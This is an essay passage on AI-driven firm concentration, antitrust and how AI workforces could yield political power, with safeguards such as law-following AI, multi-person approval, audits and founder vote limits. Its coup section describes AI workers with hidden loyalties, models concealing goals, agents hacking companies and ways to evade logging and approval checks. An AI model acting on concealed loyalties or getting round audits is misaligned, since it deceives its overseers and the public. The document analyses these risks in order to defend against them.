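So it matters whether developers keep their best models for internal use. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra point out that this put them ahead of their competitors. A developer could give itself the same head start, but it would forgo the rent from customers, and a company with compute bills like Anthropic's cannot forgo much. Holding a model back makes sense when its AI workers earn the developer more than a customer would pay for them. This is more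 likely when competition has pushed rents down close to running costs, as Korinek and Vipra believed it had in 2024. Internal use would become the main use only if a developer had a model that nobody could match and enough income from older models to pay for it.

### The case that AI is not a natural monopoly

The most direct challenge to the idea that AI will concentrate comes from the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, in an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, answer scholars who compare AI developers to railways. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, then

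*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Goldstein and Salib base their reply on three features of the industry. The first is that followers can catch up cheaply. Training the best model is expensive, but the cost of training a model of any given quality halves about every eight months. Performance also rises very slowly with compute, so a developer that accepts a slightly worse model saves a lot of money. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a much better model, after a training run that cost just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib argue that the railways would have had little monopoly power if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century.

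The V3 figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this and reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research. The delay is a larger problem. Their essay describes matching a model six months later as cheap, but at the rate of falling costs they cite, doing so would still cost about 60 per cent as much as the original. V3 came about 21 months after GPT-4.

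Followers also face rising costs, because each year's best model costs more than the last. If the best model costs $1 billion this year, matching it a year later costs about $350 million. If frontier spending triples each year, next year's best model costs $3 billion, and matching that one a year later costs more than $1 billion. The follower still pays about a third of what the leader paid, but its bill also triples every year. Fast following therefore probably keeps prices down for some time without keeping down the cost of entry.

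Goldstein and Salib also compare training costs with the size of the market. They put the training of GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of running models for ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at over $13 billion. On those figures, one firm could serve everybody for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model would spend $7 billion between them. The market is therefore still a natural monopoly by the formal definition. Their example of a ping-pong ball factory, where a second firm may build once the first factory is full, does not quite fit, because a trained model is a file with no capacity limit and only the data centres can fill up. Their argument is better understood as a claim that the waste from having two firms is small.

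It may be larger than they suggest. Half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training. If all of that counts as a fixed cost, two firms would together use 50% more compute than one to do the same work. Some of the extra compute would add variety, since two research programmes do not produce identical models.

The second feature concerns data. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Engineers write the problems and build the virtual settings, so Goldstein and Salib consider user data almost irrelevant. Their argument is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. They concede that an AI learning an electrician's work might have to watch real jobs. Much of the economy is more like the electrician's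 work, and there the loop Hadfield and Koh describe could still favour whoever has the most AI workers. Building practice problems is another fixed cost, which a large developer can spread over more customers.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power is useful. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to push them but not so much that they cannot profit from a discovery. Goldstein and Salib think that about four frontier developers with many close followers may be near the best arrangement, and that governments should do nothing for now. Their view depends on the followers continuing to compete away the leaders' profits. The benefits of market power may justify tolerating some concentration, but they give no reason to expect that concentration will be low.

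History supports their view in one respect. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though in 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computers than any start-up.

Even if Goldstein and Salib are right about prices, a few companies could supply enormous AI workforces. They imagine four AI companies that have automated about 6 per cent of the world economy by 2045. Competition holds their profits to 1 per cent of revenue, so none has market power in the usual sense. But each takes in $10 trillion a year, about 1.5 per cent of world output, which is a larger share than any company has today. Goldstein and Salib call such companies "immensely powerful". Their analysis leaves out chips and cloud computing, and they agree that those markets look more concentrated than the market for models.

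### Open models, rented compute and several suppliers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained file for others to download and run, so *F* is zero for anyone who uses it. In the earlier example, using an open model would cut what a firm with a million AI workers pays for each one from $15,000 to $5,000, slightly less than the example firm pays. Open models would keep AI labour widely spread if they stayed close to the frontier and somebody kept paying to train them.

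A company needs a reason to give its model away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, and that as a latecomer it had no other way to matter. Such reasons can cease to apply, and the Llama licence also excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, to keep other social networks from benefiting. Running an open model still requires chips, so whoever owns the compute influences how many AI workers everybody else can run.

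Renting compute can spread AI labour by letting a firm with no data centre load an open model and direct a large AI workforce for a week. But this works only while there is spare capacity and its owners will sell it to anyone. In a shortage, developers that signed long contracts years earlier get the chips first. Korinek and Vipra cite an early 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, though Google now makes rival chips.

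Customers can also divide their work between suppliers. Goldstein and Salib expect many to do so indefinitely, because one model may be better at code and another at mathematics. This limits a developer's power to withhold AI workers as well as its power to raise prices. A bank that divides its AI workforce equally between two developers loses only half of it if one of them cuts the bank off. But Korinek and Vipra expect inertia to make customers much harder to win away, and they note that flat subscription fees discourage people from paying for a second service. For the protection to last, dividing the work would have to remain easy even after a company had spent years fitting its procedures to one model.

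### Whether a firm with abundant AI labour would keep growing

All of this concerns companies that supply AI workers, but a firm might also grow by using more and more of them itself. The usual starting point for studying why firms grow is Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase asked why companies exist when prices could coordinate everything. He answered that using a market has costs, because people have to find out prices, negotiate, and write a contract for each exchange. A company replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

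Coase then asked why one big firm does not produce everything. He argued that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying in the market or leaving the work to another firm. Internal costs rise with size because the person in charge has more to manage and makes more mistakes about where to put people and machines. Workers who prefer small firms may also want higher pay to join a large one.

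AI workers could weaken all of these limits. Hadfield and Koh suggest that the obstacles to growth are "*intrinsic* to humans but not to AI". People can share only some of what they know, and most dislike work enough to need supervision, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and a developer can, in principle, train them not to shirk. AI workers also have no preference for small firms. Dwarkesh points out that a firm could copy whole teams that worked well together, and asks why it would then pay another company's markup for anything.

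The economy could shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries, according to a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh that Hadfield and Koh describe. Firms in the model can merge their abilities or split them up, and the shift happens as it becomes cheaper to keep unrelated abilities in one firm and as different markets come to need similar ones. An authority that waited for a steady trend might see very little before the shift. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms need not have market power, so the authority might have no grounds to act under antitrust law afterwards.

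Coase noted in a 1937 footnote on the telephone that most inventions lower both the cost of organising a firm and the cost of using the market. Firms grow or shrink according to which falls more, so an invention's effect on their size is hard to predict. AI agents can lower the cost of using the market by searching for suppliers, comparing offers and drafting contracts. *Going Headless?* (2026) argues that customers used to buy complete AI products for accounting or law because joining separate parts was too much trouble. Now that an agent can do the joining, the paper argues, customers will pay only for the parts it cannot easily assemble.

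*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) models how a shared standard could let many small specialists do work that once needed a large company. Connecting 100 suppliers directly to one another takes 4,950 connections, but only 100 are needed if they all follow one standard. The result holds only if the cost of checking the work grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved in a task. If a fault could come from any combination of suppliers, someone would have to check the combinations, and the savings would disappear. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds such systems, so their forecast suits their business. But they list cases where they expect the opposite, such as industries with heavy capital costs or regulation, and they accept that suppliers of models and cloud computing may become very large while their customers get smaller.

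Some of a firm's internal costs may also remain after automation. A developer cannot write down everything it wants from an AI worker, just as an employer cannot put everything in a contract, so somebody still has to check that the work serves the firm. Klein and Wieczorek add Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can keep up with knowledge scattered across an economy. Dwarkesh accepts a version of this argument, that a firm that plans everything internally still needs profits and losses to learn when its plan is wrong. Copying may make planning worse. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent make the same mistakes, so their errors do not cancel out. An insurer staffed by copies of one model could misjudge a new risk across its whole business at once, whereas separate insurers might misjudge it in different ways.

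### Models and data on firm size

Recent research deals more with the shape of firms than with their size. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) argues that AI reduces the number of management layers a firm needs. A firm with 10,000 front-line positions and four levels of supervision needs an average of 10 subordinates per manager, since 10⁴ is 10,000. With two levels, the average is 100. Fewer people then stand between the head of the firm and the work, although the number of front-line positions stays the same.

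*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) sets a limit on how many subordinates a manager can have, because some decisions still need a person. If each subordinate takes at least one fiftieth of a manager's time, no amount of AI will let that manager supervise more than 50. Whether real firms have such a minimum is unknown. The paper also cites a study of more than 3,100 public companies, which found that firms cut layers of management after adopting AI.

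Data on how AI adoption relates to firm size is limited. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption among large American companies has more than quadrupled from 5 per cent in 2022, with technology firms far ahead. Within the technology sector, firms with more advanced adoption tend to have more employees and a higher market value relative to their assets. This is equally consistent with AI helping firms grow and with large, successful firms being the ones that can afford to adopt it.

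Employee counts will also become a worse measure of a company's size. A company that replaced 10,000 employees with 50,000 AI workers would look smaller in most official statistics, even though it would direct five times as much labour.

For the example firm, Coase's question is whether to keep renting out its 45 million AI workers. Suppose an insurer pays $6,000 a year for one of them and gets $8,000 worth of work. The firm could sell insurance itself and keep the whole $8,000, but it would have to find customers, obtain a licence and learn which claims to doubt. If that costs less than $2,000 a year per worker, the firm gains by taking the work over. It is more likely to gain if internal coordination gets cheaper, and less likely if the insurer finds better uses for the workers it rents.

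Taxes affect the choice too. Coase observed that a sales tax makes firms larger, because it falls on market exchanges but not on the same exchanges inside a firm. A tax on the sale of AI output, like the one in Casar's bill, would have the same effect. If the tax came to $500 a worker and the example firm could not pass it on, the firm would gain by taking over the insurer's work at any cost up to $2,500.

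## How an AI workforce could become political power, and limits on the person in charge

Directing millions of AI workers does not by itself give a firm political power. A government can tax the firm, fine it or shut it down, and use police and armies to enforce its decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how this could change. The report, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, considers how one person or a small group might use AI to seize a state illegally.

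### The argument in steps

The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can seize or hold a state alone today. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse.
2. AI will become better than the best human experts at the work that matters for taking power, such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and cheap enough to run in millions of copies.
3. Companies, armies and governments will hand much of their work to AI, partly because they fear that rivals will do it first.
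4. Some leader will be able to make those AI workers obey them personally, or will keep the strongest systems to themselves.
5. Other people will not notice in time, or will no longer be able to stop it.

If all five premises hold, a handful of people could take control of a country, even an established democracy, with almost no human help. The third premise is not always necessary, because a leader whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might succeed even if the army and civil service had automated very little.

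Forethought divides the fourth premise into three risk factors. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader, trained by its developer to put that person's orders first. This could happen without a plot. Forethought imagines a company that trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some staff ask for ethical limits, but managers refuse because the limits would slow the work. The AI engineers would then carry out a legal order that helped the chief executive seize power later. In another scenario, an army trains its AI to obey both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify which takes priority.

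AI workers could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until a chosen moment, though in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover. Hiding a loyalty in a major model would also have taken a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. If AI workers did that work instead, there might be no colleagues to notice, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next.

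The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Many employees of an AI company can now use its best model, and the public gets a restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to let fewer people use them, but a chief executive could probably insist on keeping full access. Exclusive access would make hidden loyalties harder to detect, because outside auditors would have to use weaker models to examine the best ones.

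### Economic routes to the same power

A firm might gain political power without breaking any law. 80,000 Hours points out that governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work more, pay more tax and rebel less. If automation left AI companies paying nearly all the taxes, a government would have more to lose by offending those companies than by neglecting the public. Elections might continue, but events could move too fast for a vote every few years to have much influence.

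Rich countries are a long way from this. In 2024, taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue. States that depend on oil revenue show how the problem could develop, since many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in who pays for the government, at least if they are in place first.

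Suppose AI companies paid half of all taxes in the example firm's country, and the example firm paid 60 per cent of that half. The government would then get 30 per cent of its tax revenue from a company that one person controls. The founder could threaten to leave, but data centres are hard to move and the state could seize them. The threat would be more credible if the government also relied on the firm's AI workers to run its tax office.

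A firm or country might also outgrow the rest of the world. If its share of world output is *s*₀ at the start, and it grows at a yearly rate *g* while everyone else grows at *r*, its share *s* after *t* years follows from

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *s*₀ / (1 − *s*₀) × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*))^*t*

In a hypothetical case, a firm starts with 1.5 per cent of world output, about the size of the AI companies that Goldstein and Salib imagine, and the rest of the world grows by 5 per cent a year.

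| Firm's yearly growth | Years to reach half of world output | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 189 |
| 50% | 12 | 25 |
| 100% | 6 | 14 |

So this route requires extraordinary growth for a decade or more. The firm would have to keep its technical lead throughout, and governments would have years to tax it or break it up. Its growth would also enrich other people, because it would have to buy land, electricity and machines from them. 80,000 Hours thinks a firm or country could outgrow the world only with a concerted effort and privileged access to the best technology. It calls all the economic routes "quite speculative", including one in which the leader in AI is the first to claim resources in space.

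### Reasons to expect power to stay dispersed

The first premise is right about most of history, but coups have never needed the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the other forces did not intervene. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt a coup, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader with a small force of obedient machines would still have to worry that the human soldiers might intervene. The danger therefore grows with the share of the army that is automated, and nobody knows what share would be enough for a coup.

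The second premise depends on AI that did not exist in April 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. Models have improved a great deal since then, but none that Epoch tried in its own office in November 2026 met its standard for an employee. Replacing soldiers would also require capable robots. If robotics advances slowly, the routes that rely on persuasion, strategy or money will become possible well before those that rely on force.

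Much of the case for exclusive access depends on the feedback loop in AI research. If the loop is weak, a company that automates its research won't stay far ahead of its rivals for long. A weak loop would do less to prevent open loyalty, since a president could still staff the government with obedient AI workers no better than those on public sale.

Competition has a similarly mixed effect. When several companies sell models of about the same quality, journalists, courts and opposition parties can use AI to check the people in power, and one company's models can help audit another's. But competition between countries could push armies to deploy AI before testing it properly. Forethought thinks a single leading project would make a coup considerably more likely, but still sees a serious risk if there are several.

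Existing institutions may also resist a seizure of power. Voters, the media and most politicians would lose from one and would try hard to prevent it if they understood what was happening. 80,000 Hours worries that they might not understand, because people may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, and companies may keep their most important work secret. A gradual shift in which each step looks reasonable would probably be harder to resist than an open coup.

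AI may also be too unreliable to trust with a seizure of power. A person who orders AI workers to commit treason has to believe that they will obey, keep the secret and not turn on their leader afterwards. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) mentions many recent incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies, which should make a plotter hesitate. But unreliability deters only people who notice it, and Forethought points out that someone might attempt a coup with AI that only seemed loyal, and succeed for a time before losing control of it.

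These objections make a sudden coup by the head of an AI company look unlikely in the near future. The company would need a large and lasting lead, or hidden loyalties in its AI systems that survived every test, and it would still face an army it did not command. A head of state already has legal authority over the army and the civil service, and could present each step towards a loyal AI workforce as a gain in efficiency. Limits on company founders should therefore not simply move their power to officials. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about government oversight of AI companies, which could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for the officials who oversee it.

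### AI that obeys the law before its operator

Market rules determine how many firms there are and how they treat customers, but they do little to limit what the head of each firm may order AI workers to do. The most direct limit would apply to the AI workers themselves.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse illegal means of carrying out legal ones. The agents would otherwise be loyal to the people they work for. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and argue that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

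Earlier scholars expected programmers to translate each law into code, which works badly for laws that depend on words like "reasonable". Today's models can read the laws themselves. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. This is good evidence that a model can work out what the law requires, but it doesn't show that the model will refuse a powerful person's order. A model that refuses reliably in tests might not do so in real use.

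The proposal matters most for governments. Fear of prison, a lawsuit or disgrace may deter a police officer from breaking the law, but it does not deter an AI worker. The officials who direct the AI often have legal immunity, and some can hope for a pardon. Few people at the workshop disputed that the threat of punishment would restrain a government's AI workers less than it restrains its human staff. Participants were more divided about private companies. Some thought that making companies liable for their AI agents, much as employers are liable for employees, would make them careful enough. Others doubted it, because insurers would pay many of the claims, and insurance does not seem to have made companies much better at cybersecurity.

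O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel to this status in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality.

Even perfect obedience to the law would leave gaps. Forethought warns that building a hidden loyalty into a model may not be illegal. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what the law is, and a leader who controls the legislature can change the law. People also resent perfect enforcement, even of traffic laws they support. Somebody would also have to decide whether AI workers should follow a statute's wording or its purpose. If legislatures left that decision to developers, a rule meant to limit developers' power would give them a say in how the law works for everyone.

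A legislature could require AI models to be designed to follow the law, and a government agency could refuse to buy models that failed a test of whether they do. But the developer would still train the models, so a founder who could order a new training run, or obtain a version without safeguards, would have AI workers that obeyed any order. Forethought therefore recommends security strong enough to stop even senior executives from using such versions unobserved, and suggests that companies might avoid making them at all.

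### Approval by several people

A company or an army could require several people to agree before AI workers did anything consequential. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests either that several senior officials approve each major order, perhaps with a court able to veto it, or that each junior officer commands only a few machines. A general would then have to persuade human subordinates, as generals do now. Inside an AI company, several people might have to approve any work on a model without safeguards, and projects that use more compute might need more approvals.

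Suppose that an approver has a one in five chance of agreeing to an improper order. If three approvers decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than 1 per cent. If the founder chose all three for their loyalty, their decisions would not be independent and the chance might be close to 100 per cent. So it matters more who appoints the approvers than how many there are.

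Two people must act together at several points in handling and launching American nuclear weapons, so no single officer can fire one. But the president alone can order a launch. A company could easily end up with a similar arrangement that requires every engineer, but not the chief executive, to get a second signature.

Software could enforce the rule by blocking each job until every approver had agreed to it. To keep the founder from removing the rule, the board or a regulator would have to appoint the approvers, and the founder would have to be unable to dismiss them or rewrite the software. A founder might also get around the rule by dividing a large project into parts too small to need approval, or by declaring an emergency. Because approval takes time, many people inside the company would want to drop it in a race with competitors.

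### Records and outside audits of internal use

Customers don't see what a developer's internal AI workers do, so outsiders depend on records. Forethought recommends that AI companies log internal use and have people review the logs afterwards, comparing what each person asked for with that person's official duties. Reviewing a long period helps because a single request may look innocent. Drafting one letter to a senator is ordinary lobbying, but drafting ten thousand coordinated letters, each tailored to a particular politician's fears and ambitions, might warrant questions.

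A second kind of audit examines the models for hidden loyalties. The auditors would need access to the model's inner workings, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced it. The company could also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places, so that anyone could later check whether the file had been altered. A matching fingerprint shows only that the model has not changed since the fingerprint was made, so it cannot reveal a loyalty that was already there.

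A founder can easily evade an audit that the company arranged for itself by cancelling the contract, withholding important files or moving sensitive work to computers that keep no logs. A legally required audit would be harder to evade, especially if an outside body held a copy of the logs and compared them with the compute the company was using. If the logs accounted for 10 million AI workers and the chips could run 15 million, the auditor would know to ask about the other 5 million. The gap would not prove wrongdoing, because estimates of how many AI workers a given amount of compute can run are uncertain.

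Governments can also write such conditions into their contracts to buy AI. Forethought considers contracts especially promising because they are fairly easy to put in place and would address a large part of the risk. A government cannot change the terms on its own, so the limits would bind officials as well as the company. So that the government is not the only inspector, Forethought would also give information to legislators from every major party, independent auditors and a significant number of the company's own employees.

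### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who sees the founder misuse AI workers can warn the board, a regulator or the press. Forethought recommends secure ways to report and protection from retaliation, in case other forms of openness fail. California passed a law in 2025 that protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it probably wouldn't cover reports of a founder's plan to gain power by lawful means.

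Courts and labour regulators can enforce such protection, and a founder cannot repeal it. But a founder can arrange to have fewer people who might report anything. If *n* employees know about some misconduct and each has an independent chance *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each employee has a 1 per cent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one will is 99 per cent in a workforce of 500, but only 18 per cent in a workforce of 20. These figures are rough because real employees influence one another, but automation weakens this safeguard by leaving fewer employees who might speak up, even if the law stays the same.

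Forethought suggests that AI systems could alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This would restore some of the scrutiny a company loses when it replaces its staff with AI, but it would also produce false alarms, and a developer that controlled the training could remove the behaviour. Forethought also wants human employees to keep some influence over AI development after AI can replace them. A regulator could enforce this by requiring different human teams to control different stages of the work, although the founder would still have an incentive to choose agreeable people.

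### Limits on founder voting control

Forethought recommends strong, independent boards, but a founder with most of the shareholder votes can replace the directors. Many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 10 per cent of the shares and each carries ten votes, while every other share carries one, the founder has

10 × 10 / (10 × 10 + 90 × 1) = 53 per cent

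of the votes. A rule of one vote per share would reduce this to 10 per cent. A milder rule could let the extra votes expire after a fixed number of years, or once the company directed more than a certain number of AI workers.

Legislatures could impose such rules through company law, and stock exchanges could make them a condition of listing. In 1988 the US Securities and Exchange Commission tried a limited version, barring exchanges from listing companies that took voting rights away from existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1990 because the commission had exceeded its authority. A listing rule would not cover companies that stay private, and a founder could avoid one country's company law by incorporating in another.

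Limits on founders' votes act slowly. A chief executive with no shares can direct every AI worker in the company until the board intervenes, and the board may learn about the company mainly from reports that AI workers have written. Forethought proposes that AI workers should not help executives undermine oversight by the board or the shareholders. This rule would make limits on founders' votes more effective, because without it directors might have the power to dismiss the chief executive but never learn that they should.

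### Delaware's proposal for companies that AI would run

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, has drafted a bill that would allow companies with almost no people in them. Each artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would have a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. The draft dates from June 2026 and nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Quinn also describes a shop in San Francisco where, as an experiment, an AI agent called Luna already sets prices and hires employees.

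Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that autonomous businesses will appear regardless of the law, so it is better to give them a legal form that makes them visible and lets people sue them or shut them down. Delaware would test this legal form for 30 months. A committee would admit each company, and officials could suspend one or order it to close. Patibanda-Sanchez, who is Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the AI company leading the partnership that is developing the framework, so both have an interest in its success.

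The bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires each AIC to have exactly one owner, called the member, but its membership rules do not limit how many AICs one member may have. Its general rules allow the member to be a person or a Delaware company. During the test, only companies and other organisations could apply, so an individual would have to own an AIC through such an organisation.

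Responsibility for harm would fall first on the AIC. The draft presumes that an AI agent intends whatever consequences a reasonable person would have foreseen, so the AIC could not escape a claim by arguing that software has no intentions. The member would normally owe nothing beyond the capital the AIC needs, but would be liable if they used the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or allowed it to do business they knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

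The rules on capital could make this protection weaker than it looks. An AIC's assets must exceed its debts by a set margin, and the member must add money whenever necessary. Suppose an AIC with $1 million in assets causes $50 million of damage and loses in court. Read literally, the draft would require the member to supply the difference and would let the injured party enforce that duty. But another clause frees the member from the company's debts, so a court would have to decide which clause prevails.

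Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the protection excessively generous, according to TechSpot. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents in October and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation. Delaware has a financial motive, since company taxes and fees supply roughly a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed out that AICs would bring in more. This is a small, current example of a government that depends on companies and writes rules to attract them.

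The draft includes some of the limits described above. The AI agent must keep a signed record of every action, officials may inspect the records, and the member must be able to switch the agent off. But the state could withhold most of the records it received from the public. The member could also change the agent's abilities and training, and would need to amend the operating agreement only if the agreement's summary of them became inaccurate. One person could therefore decide what kind of manager the company had, while the law treated most of the manager's acts as the company's own.

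### The founder of the example firm

The example firm's founder controls most of the firm's votes and directs 15 million AI workers inside it. Another 45 million are rented to customers, who would soon notice if those workers began to break the law. A rule that AI must obey the law would therefore be harder to check, and easier for the founder to evade, with the internal workers than with the rented ones.

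The founder could also do a great deal without breaking the law. Suppose the country's legislature has 500 members and the founder assigns a million AI workers to lobbying. That is 2,000 for each legislator, enough to study every speech, answer every objection and help with the next campaign. Most of this might be legal. A spending limit on lobbying might do little to restrain it, because internal AI workers cost the firm far less than human lobbyists. Lawmakers would need to count the AI workers, or at least require the firm to disclose them.

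A rule requiring three outsiders to approve any project with more than 100,000 AI workers would cover the lobbying campaign, unless the founder split it into eleven projects of about 91,000 each. The approvers would need to see the logs to spot the split, and an outside body would need its own copy in case the founder altered the originals. If only 20 employees still knew what the internal workforce was doing, whistleblower protections would add little.

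Cutting the founder's share of the votes to 10 per cent would let other shareholders choose a new chief executive, who would then direct the same 15 million workers. The founder would no longer have permanent control of those workers, but the chief executive's position would be just as powerful.

If a court split the firm in two, the founder might still control both halves. Shareholders usually receive shares in each new company in proportion to their old holdings, as John D. Rockefeller did when the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Unless the court also made the founder sell one set of shares or give up the extra votes, the founder could choose the boards of both companies, each with 30 million AI workers.

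## What antitrust law can do about a firm that grows large on AI labour

A court that split the example firm would be enforcing competition law, which doesn't cover much of what makes the founder's position alarming. Judges in American antitrust cases look for conduct that weakens competition and so leaves buyers with higher prices, worse products or less choice. The law protects workers in a similar way by barring companies from agreeing to hold wages down. But a company breaks no antitrust rule by dismissing people because AI can do their jobs, or by having its AI workers lobby every member of a legislature.

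### Wages and prices when one firm supplies the AI

Even the familiar kind of harm could be large. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys its AI from a foreign supplier. Firms in one sector, which might be care homes and restaurants, employ only people, while firms in the other can replace all their unskilled staff with AI. The dismissed workers look for jobs in the first sector, where each extra worker adds less output than the last, so unskilled wages fall.

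The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI work, which raises the cost of everything the second sector makes. It can also charge each firm an access fee, however little AI the firm uses. The access fee leaves room for fewer firms, so customers have fewer products to choose from.

Suppose that people spend half their income on each sector and that displacement cuts the unskilled wage from 100 to 65. If prices in the first sector stay the same, the cost of living changes with the square root of the price in the second.

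| | Unskilled wage | Price in AI-using sector | Cost of living | What the wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| AI at a competitive price | 65 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 92 |
| AI from a monopolist | 65 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 69 |

The figures are invented, but they follow the pattern Athey and Scott Morton call double harm. Displaced workers lose a little even when AI is cheap, and much more when a monopolist keeps it expensive.

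The monopolist's fees are limited because firms can go back to employing people, which becomes more attractive as other firms adopt AI and wages fall. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges the most it can without driving firms to give up AI, and so keeps most of the savings. If a government caps the usage fee, the monopolist raises the access fee instead, so a regulator would have to control both.

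The whole country can lose as well. In the model, the ratio of welfare with AI to welfare without it is

(*c*₀ / *c*₁)^*α* × (*F* / (*F* + *φ*))^(*α* / (*σ* − 1)) × *Y*₁ / *Y*₀

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the unit costs in the AI-using sector before and after AI, *α* is the share of spending that goes to that sector, *F* is the fixed cost of starting a firm, *φ* is the access fee, *σ* measures how readily customers switch between products, and *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are national income before and after AI. In an example with *α* = 0.5 and *σ* = 3, AI cuts unit costs by 10 per cent, the access fee is a tenth of *F*, and national income falls by 5 per cent because fees go abroad and wages drop. The ratio is then 1.054 × 0.976 × 0.95, or about 0.98, so the country would have been about 2 per cent better off without AI. Firms still adopt it because no firm takes account of how its own decision affects wages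 or national income.

Other economists see some benefit in expensive AI. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a monopolist's high price slows adoption, which narrows the wage gap between workers AI helps and workers it replaces. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate that a developer concerned mainly with stable employment should at first charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially if its AI threatens low-paid jobs. A developer that weighed everybody's welfare should price closer to cost.

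The disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about how firms adopt AI. Athey and Scott Morton assume that each firm automates either all of its unskilled work or none of it, so a slightly higher fee brings back no jobs and only raises prices. Where firms automate bit by bit, a higher fee would save some jobs. They also assume that the supplier's profits go abroad. The United States would keep much of that money, though they think the model is still a useful approximation if the profits do not spread widely through the economy.

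### Which market the firm might monopolise

Section 2 of the Sherman Act (1890) makes it illegal to monopolise any part of trade. The Supreme Court gave the modern test in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a case about a company with 87 per cent of the market for centrally monitored burglar and fire alarms. The government had to show that Grinnell had monopoly power in some market and had wilfully gained or kept it, rather than simply growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell lost because it had bought control of its main competitors and divided territory with them.

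So the government has to name a market first. Authorities usually ask whether a single seller of everything in the proposed market could profitably raise its price by about 5 per cent. Suppose AI workers rent for $6,000 a year and cost $5,000 to run, as in the earlier examples. A 5 per cent rise adds $300, which takes the profit on each worker from $1,000 to $1,300. The seller gains unless it loses more than

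1 − 1,000 / 1,300 = 23 per cent

of its rentals. If more customers than that would go back to human staff, then human staff belong in the market too, and the example firm's share of it shrinks.

This test can mislead a court when the price is already high. In 1956 the Supreme Court cleared the chemical company du Pont, which made nearly three quarters of American cellophane, because cellophane was less than a fifth of all flexible wrapping. Economists have criticised the decision ever since, because a monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, and at that price other products look like good substitutes. The AI monopolist that Athey and Scott Morton describe charges the most that firms will pay before they return to employing people. A court that saw those firms close to switching back might conclude that the supplier had plenty of competition.

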